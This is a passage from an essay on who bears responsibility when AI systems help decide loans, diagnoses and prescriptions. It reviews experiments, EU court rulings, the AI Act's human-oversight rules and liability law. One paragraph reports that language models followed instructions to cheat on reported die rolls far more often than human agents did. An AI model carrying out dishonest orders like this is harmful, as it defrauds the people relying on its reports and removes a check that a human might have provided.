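| 3: imagining oneself (296 people) | Loans too large to repay | 48.49 | 58.85 | 10.36 | 0.52 |
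| 4: observing (601 people) | Discriminatory lending | 55.08 | 64.10 | 9.02 | 0.40 |
| 4: imagining oneself | Discriminatory lending | 45.30 | 55.64 | 10.34 | 0.46 |

The effect size is the gap divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The paper gives the score of 64.59 as 65.59 elsewhere, which would make the largest gap 14 points, but 64.59 fits its other calculations better.

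People who imagined themselves working with a human colleague took less than half the responsibility, which fits people's well-known tendency to judge themselves leniently. With an AI partner, they took 7 to 10 points more, although the story gave them no reason to think they had done anything wrong. The seriousness of the mistake made no significant difference.

The averages may hide a sharp disagreement. In the case of the falsified information, the scores for two humans clustered around 50, while the scores for a human and an AI were about twice as spread out. This could mean that roughly 30% of participants assigned all the responsibility to the human and the rest split it evenly, perhaps because a minority believe that an AI cannot be responsible for anything. It could also mean that opinions varied more widely around a higher average, with the presence of an AI shifting most people's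 judgement a little.

### The freedom people think the human had

Nyilasy and colleagues think the responsibility gap is explained by perceived autonomy, meaning how free each member seems to decide how to do the work. In the second experiment, participants also rated which member had more independence, more say and more opportunity to act without consulting anyone. They gave the human about 71 out of 100 when the partner was an AI and about 53 when it was another human. This difference statistically accounted for 5.33 points of the average responsibility gap of 12.15, leaving 6.82 points unexplained.

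The researchers also tested two other explanations and found support for neither. One was that people take responsibility because working with an AI threatens their sense of their own worth, but participants with an AI partner did not feel significantly more threatened. The other was that people blame the human because an AI seems to lack a mind. Participants did rate the AI lower on abilities such as telling right from wrong, but these ratings did not predict how they divided the responsibility. If that is correct, participants seem to have held the human more responsible because they thought the human was freer to act, which differs from the reasoning of the philosophers who excuse AI because it lacks moral understanding.

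The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility, so some may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. A better test would vary autonomy in the story, for example by letting the AI approve loans alone in one version and requiring the employee's approval in another. The researchers propose studying such differences and suggest that the effect might reverse if the AI had broad authority or the human had to follow a strict procedure.

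Participants may also have been guessing who probably made the mistake, rather than making a moral judgement about who should answer for it. Falsifying a client's income suggests a motive, and a wrong file number looks like a typing error, so both could seem more likely to be the human's doing. Many people associate discriminatory lending with AI, and the gaps for it were somewhat smaller. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this explanation is only a possibility.

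The experiments have other limits. Participants imagined a bank and had nothing at stake, and all the stories were about lending. The researchers posted their data and code, but they did not preregister the experiments by publicly committing to their predictions and analyses beforehand. The scale also left out the bank that set up the team and the developer that built the AI, so participants who mostly blamed the bank had no way to say so.

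### Blaming the machine and cheating through it

Other research seems to point the opposite way. The Melbourne paper cites several studies in which people readily blamed an AI after an error, or blamed it more than a human for the same error. It also mentions the anger in 2025 over extremist posts by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The Grok example is weaker than it looks, because much of the anger was at the company, and the lending experiments didn't include a party of that kind.

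Part of the conflict may come from how the experiments presented the AI. When people judge an AI that acted alone, they have no human teammate to compare it with. In the lending experiments, the AI worked with a person, and participants could assign less responsibility to the AI only by assigning more to the person. People can also lose trust in an AI and still blame the person who worked with it. Someone might never want the bank to use its AI again and also think the employee should have caught the mistake.

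Research on how people behave before any harm has happened raises a different challenge. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked people to report ten die rolls and paid them one US cent for each point they reported. Only the participants saw the rolls, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

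The others had a machine report for them. When they had to write a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 6", about 75% were honest. About half were honest when they chose examples for the machine to learn from, and about 15% were honest when they only had to set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second experiment, in which people could choose whether to use the machine, had almost the same results. Unlike the lending experiments, these were preregistered and involved small amounts of real money.

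Köbis and colleagues suggest that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without telling the machine to lie, which makes it easier to keep thinking of themselves as honest. They measured cheating but not how responsible people felt. Their results also suggest that the vagueness of the instructions mattered more than the use of a machine. When 390 people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions called for some dishonesty, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked for more dishonesty from an AI than from a human.

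When people asked for full cheating, three of the four language models tested obeyed 98% of the time and the fourth 79%. Human agents were much more likely to refuse, even though obeying would have earned them money. These models are now old, but a bank that replaces an employee with an AI may still lose someone who would have objected to a dishonest order.

The two sets of findings can both be true, because the people in them had different roles. Participants in the die-roll experiments set the machine's goal and kept the profit. The employee in the lending story worked beside the machine and had no stated motive for the mistake. In a real bank, a sales director might set the lending system's target while a loan officer signs its decisions. The director could then push for bad loans without asking for one, and the loan officer would be what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, the obvious human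 for auditors to blame.

### When the score is already the decision

European courts have had to decide who makes a credit decision when a machine calculates the score and a person signs the result. The main case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had turned down a woman, identified in the judgment as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

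SCHUFA was shifting responsibility from its own machine to other companies' staff, which is nearly the opposite of Air Canada's argument as the tribunal understood it.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them significantly. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person explicitly agrees. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

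Suppose a nurse applies to a bank for €12,000 to replace her car. A credit agency's software gives her 480 points, the bank hardly ever lends to anyone below 500, and a reviewer at the bank signs the refusal. The CJEU has rejected the reading that only the signature counts as the decision, because it would let companies get around Article 22 and leave people like her without protection. Under that reading, a human made the decision and the agency made none, so the nurse could not use her right to information about automated decisions against the agency. The bank could not help her much either, because lenders generally do not know how an agency arrived at a score.

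The reviewer's signature hardly ever changes who gets a loan, so signing does not make the decision hers. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when a consumer's score was too low. The software's score had therefore in effect determined the outcome before a reviewer opened the file.

Human judgement may still count. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling depends on the German court's factual finding about how banks use the scores. If the bank's reviewers regularly lent to people with low scores after reading their employment contracts and rent records, the score might no longer determine the result. The CJEU did not specify how often that would have to happen.

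A bank could test whether its reviewers are checking the software's scores by slipping in some files with deliberately wrong scores and counting how many they catch. If they catch almost none, their approval is a formality. This would tell the bank more than counting how often reviewers disagree with the software, since they may agree with it because it is usually right.

The ruling prevented the agency from avoiding its duties by pointing to the person who signed. It did not make credit scoring illegal or assign blame for any particular refusal. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the German court to determine whether German law contained a valid exception. Participants in the lending experiments tended to hold the nearest human responsible, whereas the CJEU looked for the point at which the outcome was decided.

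### The right to an explanation

If the score is the decision, the person it affects needs to know how the agency reached it. The CJEU considered this question in an Austrian case, which it summarises in *Automated credit assessment* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that her credit was not good enough. According to the judgment, published on the legal database BAILII, the information the agency later gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

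The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because she could not be expected to understand either. The agency had to explain the result in plain language, however complex the system was.

This kind of explanation is possible even when a system is opaque. The CJEU said the Austrian court could accept an explanation of how much a change in the customer's data would have changed the result. The agency could change one entry at a time in the nurse's data and run the software again. It might find that she would have scored 510 if she had lived at her address for two years instead of seven months. She could then show that the date was wrong, or argue that moving house for a hospital job is weak evidence of whether she will repay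 a loan.

She learns from this what made the difference, but not why it should. Under Kiener's distinction between reporting and answering, the agency's test is a report, and someone still has to defend marking people down for having moved recently. If several factors would each have changed the result, an agency could also mislead her by citing only the most respectable one, so a court may need to see more than she does.

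Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its trade secrets excused it from revealing anything more. The CJEU ruled that a company that makes this claim must show the protected information to the court or the data protection authority, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's right to know. Austria could not keep a rule that normally refused access whenever a trade secret was at risk.

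The right belongs to the customer, so it does not guarantee that the reviewer learns anything. After a successful request, the nurse might understand her score better than the reviewer who signed the refusal.

### What Article 14 requires and when

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

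The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it for faults, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about how much a particular bank needs. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but it has no such rule for credit scores.

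None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them until 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The postponement was part of a set of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

Even after December 2027, many existing systems may be exempt. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), apply the rules to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless of design changes. A private bank that installed a scoring system in November 2027 and made no significant changes to its design could use it for years without having to meet Article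 14. The amendments leave the GDPR largely as it was, so the nurse would keep her right to an explanation.

Article 14 also puts most of the work on developers, although a bank can undo much of what they build. If a developer adds a prominent button for overriding the score, a manager can still give reviewers so many files that they have no time to use it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on developers does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. According to Compliance Kit's *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*, another article of the Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

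### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that rules like this can work. Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people cannot do what the policies expect. He thinks the policies make matters worse, because having a human in the process makes a faulty algorithm seem safe to adopt. When the algorithm does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to oversee it.

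Part of the difficulty is a lack of time. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Green as saying that human overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. Suppose the bank's reviewer has to sign 160 refusals in an eight-hour day, or one every three minutes. If a proper check takes 20 minutes, she can do 24 a day and must sign the other 136 largely unread. If eight of the 160 refusals are wrong and she picks her 24 files at random, she will on average check only about one of the eight.

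Even with more time, a reviewer who sees only the score and the data behind it may be no better than the software at predicting who will repay a loan, and may overrule it when it is right. Green therefore proposes to shift the burden from individual overseers to institutions. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify doing so and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review the plan, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

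Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it already puts some of this burden where Green wants it. The article requires a system that people can oversee effectively. If tests show that competent reviewers cannot spot the system's errors, that is evidence that the developer, rather than the reviewers, has failed. On this reading, Green's findings are a reason to enforce the article strictly. But the article does not explicitly require developers to test whether overseers catch errors, so a regulator would have to demand such tests. Without them, a developer could satisfy the wording with a clear display and a stop button, and Green's objection would still apply.

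Another reply is that people can do some kinds of review well even if they are bad at watching a machine all day. For many automated decisions that the GDPR allows, the person affected can give her side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. If the nurse does this, the reviewer has one file, a specific complaint and perhaps a letter from the hospital that the software never received, instead of 160 files with eight mistakes to find. This kind of review is much easier, but it helps only people who know they can complain.

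Green's proposal would need some changes to fit a private bank, since voters do not normally approve a bank's software. A financial regulator could ask for the same evidence instead. His main point still applies to banks, because requiring a human to sign does little for applicants unless that person can tell when to refuse.

### What a reviewer needs before she signs

Under the conditions for blame, the reviewer can fairly be held responsible for a wrong refusal only if she could have known that something was wrong and done something about it. In practice, she needs time, information, the authority to withhold her signature, and protection from being penalised for doing so.

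The bank has to give her enough time for the checks it expects. If she has three minutes per file, it would be unfair to blame her for missing an error that takes 20 minutes to find, but fair to blame her for missing one on the first page. The manager who set the quota would bear more responsibility, like Thompson's executives, whose pressure to finish quickly makes lapses likely.

The reviewer also needs information she can check the score against, such as the nurse's employment contract, a list of the entries that lowered the score, and the kinds of applicant the software often gets wrong. If she sees only the number 480 and a green or red light, she can confirm that 480 is less than 500 but not that the nurse is a bad risk. The bank is responsible for her ignorance if it could have obtained this information and did not, but she is responsible if the information was on her screen and she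 never looked.

Authority means that the reviewer's decision stands. Many banks would want a manager to approve a loan that goes against the score, and that can be reasonable for large sums. But if the manager reinstates the refusal every time, the reviewer can only delay it. She also lacks authority if the software lets her add a comment but not change the result.

The last condition is easy to miss, because a bank may unintentionally penalise reviewers for overruling the software. Suppose the reviewer can accept a refusal with one click but must write a page of reasons to reverse it, and her daily target stays the same either way. If she lends to the nurse and the nurse defaults, the loss appears under the reviewer's name. If she wrongly turns the nurse away, the bank will probably never find out, because the nurse cannot show that she would have repaid a loan she never got. A cautious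 employee will soon learn to agree with the software. She should still object to a refusal she knows is wrong, but this pressure makes her less to blame for accepting doubtful ones.

A reviewer who lacks these things may have less freedom than people assume. If Nyilasy and colleagues are right, participants put more responsibility on the human partly because they thought the human had more freedom than the AI. That reason does not apply in a bank where the reviewer must follow the score. She may still have a duty to tell her managers that she cannot do the job properly, and once she has, they cannot claim they did not know.

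If the bank does give the reviewer enough time, the right information, real authority and protection, she is much more responsible for what she signs. Suppose the nurse's file included a debt belonging to someone else with the same name, and the reviewer had half an hour to read the file but signed the refusal without opening it. The agency would still have to explain the score and correct its data, but the reviewer would deserve blame for her part in the refusal.

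## A diagnosis that nobody can explain

A bank reviewer with enough time can check a credit score against an employment contract, but a radiologist who doubts an AI system's reading of an X-ray may have no way to check it except a biopsy. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* (Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby, 2023) describes a hypothetical radiologist who examines a tumour and thinks it may be malignant. An AI system with a better record than his classifies it as benign, with high confidence. Without the AI, he would have kept to his own view, but he has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he defers to it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, treatment starts too late, and the patient dies.

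Not even the system's makers can explain why it classified this tumour as benign. Lang and colleagues conclude that part of the responsibility for the death belongs to nobody. They accept that the radiologist may bear some of it. But he reached the decision together with a machine, and they think it would be strange to blame him for all of it just because nobody can blame the machine.

### What each party could know and control

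The radiologist had control, since he could have recommended a biopsy whatever the software's result. He knew what he had seen on the X-ray and that the software was usually more accurate than he was, but not why it disagreed with him this time. A colleague could have pointed to the edge of the tumour and explained why it looked harmless, but the radiologist could not get such an explanation from the software.

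The hospital chose the software and set the rules for using it. It could have compared the software's results with later biopsies to learn how well it worked on the hospital's own patients. It could also have required a second radiologist to read the X-ray whenever the first one disagreed with the software. Lang and colleagues doubt that a second reading will help for long, because the second radiologist may share the biases that misled the first.

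The developer could not trace this particular error either, but it could find out which kinds of tumour its system missed most often. It could then warn hospitals, retrain the system or withdraw it.

A regulator is furthest from the patient but may be able to spot patterns of error that no single hospital can. If ten hospitals each miss one cancer of the same unusual type, none of them has much reason to suspect the software. A regulator that required hospitals to report such errors would see all ten and could make the developer investigate.

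So each party had some control, and each knew or could have found out something about the risk. None of them could have known why the software misjudged this tumour, but it is not obvious that they needed to know.

### Knowing how often a system is wrong

Coeckelbergh points out that Aristotle's list of the ways people can be ignorant includes not knowing the instrument they use. A doctor who relies on an opaque system is ignorant in this way, and in a sense does not know what he is doing. Coeckelbergh considers such reliance at least excessive, and perhaps a blameworthy attempt to offload responsibility.

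Yet doctors often use things they do not fully understand. Alex London, whom Lang and colleagues discuss, observes that nobody knows exactly how some common medicines work, and that experienced doctors cannot always explain their overall impression of a patient. But doctors usually know how often a medicine helps and how often it harms. Similarly, people may know how often an AI system errs without knowing why it gave a particular output.

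A radiologist can deserve blame for deferring to the software if he knows how often it errs, even if he has no idea why it disagreed with him. Suppose the hospital has records of 200 earlier cases in which a radiologist suspected cancer and the software classified the tumour as benign. The software was right in 180 of them, and the other 20 patients had cancer. The radiologist is correct to think that the software is probably right again, but a one-in-ten chance of cancer is a good reason to do a biopsy if the biopsy is fairly safe. If he knew this figure and still sent the patient home, he would deserve blame. If only one such patient in 2,000 had had cancer, and the biopsy seriously injured one patient in 100, deferring to the software would have been reasonable and the patient's death would have been bad luck.

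Lang and colleagues ask what more anyone could expect of a radiologist who knows that the software is more accurate and has no way to resolve his disagreement with it. One answer is that he should weigh the chance that the software is wrong against the harm a biopsy might do. The software's better record gives him reason to be less confident in his suspicion, but not to drop it. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame also requires only probabilities, not an explanation of the output.

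A system's overall accuracy can be misleading, so the error rate has to be the relevant one. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* compared an AI working alone with radiologists assisted by AI, using brain scans of emergency patients who might have bleeding inside the skull. The AI found 95.91% of the bleeds and the radiologists 98.91%. The radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the AI missed, and the AI found all 12 that the radiologists missed, so each could correct the other. But the AI also flagged 12.65% of the scans without a bleed, compared with 0.17% for the radiologists. At these rates, if 500 of 10,000 scans showed a bleed, the AI would raise about 1,200 false alarms and the radiologists would miss about five bleeds. A radiologist who saw no bleed on a scan that the AI had flagged would be right more than 99% of the time.

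Not knowing how often the software is wrong is also a weaker excuse than not knowing the reasons for its output, because the error rate is much easier to find out. A hospital can count the software's mistakes even if nobody can explain its output. If the radiologist had no figures because the hospital never collected any, the hospital is more to blame than he is.

### Taking on responsibility together

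Lang and colleagues identify four duties that become hard to fulfil when a system is opaque: anticipating its errors, explaining a diagnosis to the patient, accounting for harm, and preventing the same error from happening again. They propose giving explaining and accounting to the hospital and its staff, anticipating and preventing to the developer and its programmers, and none of the four duties to the regulator.

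Everyone would do this voluntarily, without being to blame. The radiologist might tell the patient that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry to have failed in his duty. The hospital might help to cover the family's losses, and the developer would use the error to improve the system. Lang and colleagues call this "forced supererogation", a term they borrow from the philosopher Shlomo Cohen. In a forced case, declining is wrong even though nobody can blame the person for it, whereas people can usually decline to do something heroic without doing wrong.

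Their main reason is that the parties chose this situation. The developer built the system, and the hospital bought it, knowing that nobody could explain its mistakes. Lang and colleagues add that doctors who refuse to use such a system remain ignorant of whatever human readers overlook, so doctors are culpably ignorant of something whether or not they use it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that they are blameless. If every option leaves a doctor ignorant of something, it is unclear why the ignorance is culpable. A simpler reason would be that people who take a risk with someone else's health owe that person something if it goes badly, even if the risk was worth taking.

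When everyone shares a responsibility, nobody may take it. The proposal partly avoids this by giving each duty to a particular side, but both sides can still overlook an error. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the software misses more tumours on its images. The developer has a duty to anticipate errors but doesn't know about the scanner. The hospital knows about the scanner but sees software errors as the developer's responsibility. A contract could prevent this by requiring the hospital to report new equipment, the developer to repeat its tests within a month, and each side to name a person in charge. Anyone who then neglected the task would deserve blame in the ordinary way.

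Another weakness is that this account relies on volunteers. If the hospital refuses to apologise or pay, it does wrong on this account, but the family cannot blame it and can demand little from it. Doctors may also fear that an apology will lead to a lawsuit. Lang and colleagues reply that if the software reduces errors overall, doctors should face fewer claims. That may be true of the profession as a whole, but it will not reassure a radiologist whose apology is used against them in court. Radiologists are divided about who should be liable. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI and 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

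The duty to prevent a repeat is easier to fulfil than the proposal suggests. Lang and colleagues mention a New York hospital that added checks before discharge after it wrongly sent home a 12-year-old boy, who soon died of sepsis. They think the hospital owed this change to the boy and his family as well as to future patients. A hospital that cannot fix an opaque system can similarly change its procedures, for example by requiring a biopsy whenever a radiologist strongly suspects cancer.

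### Reasons owed to the patient

Most discussion of opacity concerns what the person using a system needs to know. Coeckelbergh argues that the people it affects matter at least as much, because they can rightly ask why someone made a decision about them. In his view, a human has to answer them, and the software needs to be only transparent enough for that human to do so. A good explanation selects what the listener wants and needs to know rather than listing every cause, so he recommends asking the people affected what kind of explanation would help them.

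By this standard, the radiologist could give a fairly good answer. He could say that he suspected cancer, but the software disagreed and had been right in nine out of ten such disagreements. This explains why he relied on the software, but not why it classified the tumour as benign.

It also raises the question of why he did not mention the disagreement at the time. Ryan Felder, whose work Lang and colleagues cite, argues that opaque AI can violate a patient's right to informed consent if consent includes an explanation of the diagnosis on request. This patient needed to know about the disagreement more than about how the software worked. Many people told they had a one-in-ten chance of cancer would choose a biopsy, and they could make that choice without anyone understanding the software.

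*Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* builds on Coeckelbergh's work but argues that people's demands for answers from some devices are worth satisfying. A developer could add a chat window that gives reasons for each diagnosis. But the model's stated reasons may not match what produced the diagnosis, so the doctor would still have to decide whether to repeat them to the patient.

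Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, thinks that patients lose something even when the AI is right. She thinks a patient whose insurer will not pay for life-saving treatment deserves a decision from someone who understands what that decision means for the patient's life. She therefore supports a right to a human decision in some high-stakes cases, and would let public debate determine which.

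Such a right could harm people if it kept them from using the better diagnosis. *The impact of artificial intelligence on the person-centred, doctor-patient relationship* reports an argument by Ho that uncritically preferring doctors to opaque systems that outperform them may cause preventable illness. The two concerns are compatible if the doctor considers the software's result, understands what is at stake for the patient and then decides whether to act on the result. A doctor who forwards the result unread has not made a decision in Susienka's sense.

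### How jurors judge a radiologist who misses what an AI found

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how ordinary people would judge a radiologist in a malpractice case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the experiment, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, he missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions, which differed in whether the radiologist had used AI, what the AI had found, and whether the jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

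In the brain case, just over 56% sided with the patient when the story did not mention AI. That share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and nearly 75% when the AI had found it, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake.

The jurors had some reason for this, because the AI's success suggests that the bleed was visible. But unlike the radiologist, they knew that the AI had been right this time. If a system raised as many false alarms as the one in the emergency study, a careful radiologist would have to overrule it constantly and would occasionally be wrong.

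When both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed, telling jurors how often the AI's all-clears were wrong made them more lenient toward the radiologist. The share siding with the patient fell from a half to a third. Bernstein thinks people tend to treat AI as magic that never fails. The error rate could also have counted against the radiologist, since knowing that some all-clears are wrong is a reason to look more carefully.

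A second experiment by the same research group varied when the radiologist looked at the scan. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read a version of the brain case in which the AI had correctly flagged the scan. The radiologist looked either once, after seeing the flag, or twice, before and after seeing it. He reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions. According to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) sided with the patient when the radiologist looked once, but only 74 of 140 (52.9%) did when he looked twice. The experiment cannot show whether the jurors cared about the extra look or about the radiologist forming a view before the AI could influence him.

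Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that these attitudes push radiologists to agree with AI, because anyone who disagrees and is wrong will have that disagreement used against them. Patients may then face unnecessary scans and worry. Neither experiment included someone like the radiologist who correctly suspected cancer but gave way, so the experiments do not show whether jurors would be as hard on him.

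### When overruling the AI becomes the mistake

Malpractice law generally asks what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. As AI systems improve, a careful doctor may increasingly be one who follows their advice. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, looked for signs of this among 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. Everyone read about a woman with ovarian cancer who was harmed by her chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either a standard or a non-standard dose, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

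The Americans gave an average of 5.45 to a doctor who accepted advice to use the standard dose and 4.74 to one who rejected it. The German doctors gave 6.03 and 5.31. But rejecting that advice also meant giving a non-standard dose, so these figures combine two reasons for disapproval. Comparing doctors who gave the same treatment separates the two. Among the Americans, giving a non-standard dose scored 5.16 when the AI had recommended it and 4.74 when it had not, while giving the standard dose scored 5.45 and 5.03. In both cases, the score was about 0.4 points higher when the doctor had followed the AI's advice. Even the lowest scores were above the midpoint of 4, so participants did not generally treat overruling an AI as unreasonable in itself.

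They might judge it more harshly if they knew how well the newest systems perform. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) describes a study of the company's system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* on 22 October 2026. The system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

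These numbers limit how often a physician could be right to overrule the system. In 100 very hard cases, the system would be wrong in 17, so an average physician could correct it in 17 at most. Even then, her other 19 correct diagnoses would match the system's, leaving 64 cases that only the system got right. If she insisted on her own diagnosis whenever exactly one of them was right, she would therefore be correct at most 17 times out of 81, or about one time in five. For the emergency cases, the limit is about 27%.

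Real patients are harder to examine than simulated ones, and a specialist would probably do better than a generalist. Also, not every AI system is as good. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports that only 2 of 65 radiologists trusted the tool when it conflicted with their first impression. Only 12 of the 65 thought its false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable, so their distrust may have been justified.

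With a system as good as Microsoft's, though, a doctor would need a specific reason to overrule it. She might know that someone had uploaded the wrong patient's scan, or that the system did badly on people with a rare condition. Her duty would shift from making every diagnosis herself to checking the system's inputs and knowing its weaknesses. If she overruled it on a hunch and the patient died, she could well be at fault for overruling it.

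Whether she can defend overruling the software also depends on which way she overrules it. If she orders a biopsy of a tumour it classified as benign, the patient may go through an unnecessary procedure, but if she sends home a patient whose tumour it classified as malignant, the patient may die. Overruling the software to run another test should therefore remain defensible long after overruling it to do nothing has become careless.

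### Utah's prescription renewals

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has been testing an AI system in Utah that renews prescriptions and may eventually act without a doctor to overrule it. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived those requirements, and the federal Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

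The system can renew existing prescriptions for up to 90 days at a time, except for controlled substances. Under the plan described in Fortune (2026), a doctor reviews the first 250 renewals in each category of medicine. The AI then works independently, and the company checks a random 10% of cases. About three months into the trial, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In April, the state's Medical Licensing Board nevertheless recommended suspending the trial, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* (2026) reports.

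Doctronic says its system matches doctors' decisions 99.2% of the time. That would mean about eight disagreements in every 1,000 renewals, and a 10% sample would miss most of them. The figure also does not show who was right when the system and a doctor disagreed, or whether both were wrong when they agreed.

The company says it has a malpractice insurance policy that covers the AI, but liability insurance normally pays only when somebody is liable. A doctor who signs a prescription is usually responsible for problems it causes. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that it is unclear whether the company will have the same responsibility, because courts have rarely had to consider the question. If a patient has a stroke after a prescription is wrongly renewed, there might be no settled rule that requires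 the insurer to pay.

### When nobody can show the cause

European law will soon make it clearer who is liable when software injures a patient. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even when the manufacturer was not careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

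Under the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), software now counts as a product, including software that a hospital uses over the internet. The preamble treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer, and states that a company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Matthias thought it would be unjust to hold a manufacturer responsible for what its lifts had learned to do, but the directive makes the manufacturer pay whether or not it deserves blame.

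The new rules cover products that first go on the market after 8 December 2026. Older software stays under the 1985 law, but it can come under the new one if it changes substantially, through an update or because an AI system keeps learning. The directive does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so it would not help the roofer whose payment went astray or a loan applicant whom a bank wrongly refused.

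In a hypothetical case from 2028, a radiologist in Cologne suspects that a woman has lung cancer. Diagnostic software that came on the market a year earlier classifies the spot on her scan as benign, and he does not order a biopsy. Eleven months later, another hospital finds that the cancer has spread. Her treatment and lost earnings come to €90,000, and she sues the developer.

She has to prove her injury, a defect in the software, and a link between the two. Her scan, the radiologist's note of his suspicion and the later diagnosis should make her claim plausible, so the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results. If the developer refuses, the court will presume that the software was defective.

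One missed cancer would not prove a defect, since no diagnostic tool finds every tumour. But in tests, the software missed 15% of cancers in people whose lungs have scars from tuberculosis, as hers do, and only 3% in everyone else. The instructions did not mention this, though a warning alone cannot make a defective product safe.

Nobody can show that the scars caused the software to misread her scan, but judging by its error rates, they probably did. The software misses 15 of every 100 cancers in people with such scars. It would have missed about three of those 100 without the scars, so the scars account for roughly 12 of the 15 misses, or 80%. If the software had missed only 5 of every 100, the scars would account for just 40% of the misses.

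The directive requires a court to presume a defect, or its link to the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. The directive does not define "likely" as a percentage, but 80% should be enough. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, perhaps with evidence that the cancer had already spread by the time of the first scan. It could also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but its own test results would make that very difficult.

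The developer will probably argue that the radiologist should have ordered a biopsy. Even if that is true, the developer would still owe the patient the full €90,000 under the directive, and could then try to recover part of it from the hospital under German law. In Florida, by contrast, Tesla had to pay only its 33% share of the compensation because the driver was also at fault.

She could also sue the hospital herself for malpractice. She would then generally have to prove that the radiologist was careless, and the court would probably appoint an independent medical expert. The expert would want to know how often the software was wrong when a radiologist suspected cancer, and whether the hospital had ever tracked this.

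## AI agents that broke into real systems during tests

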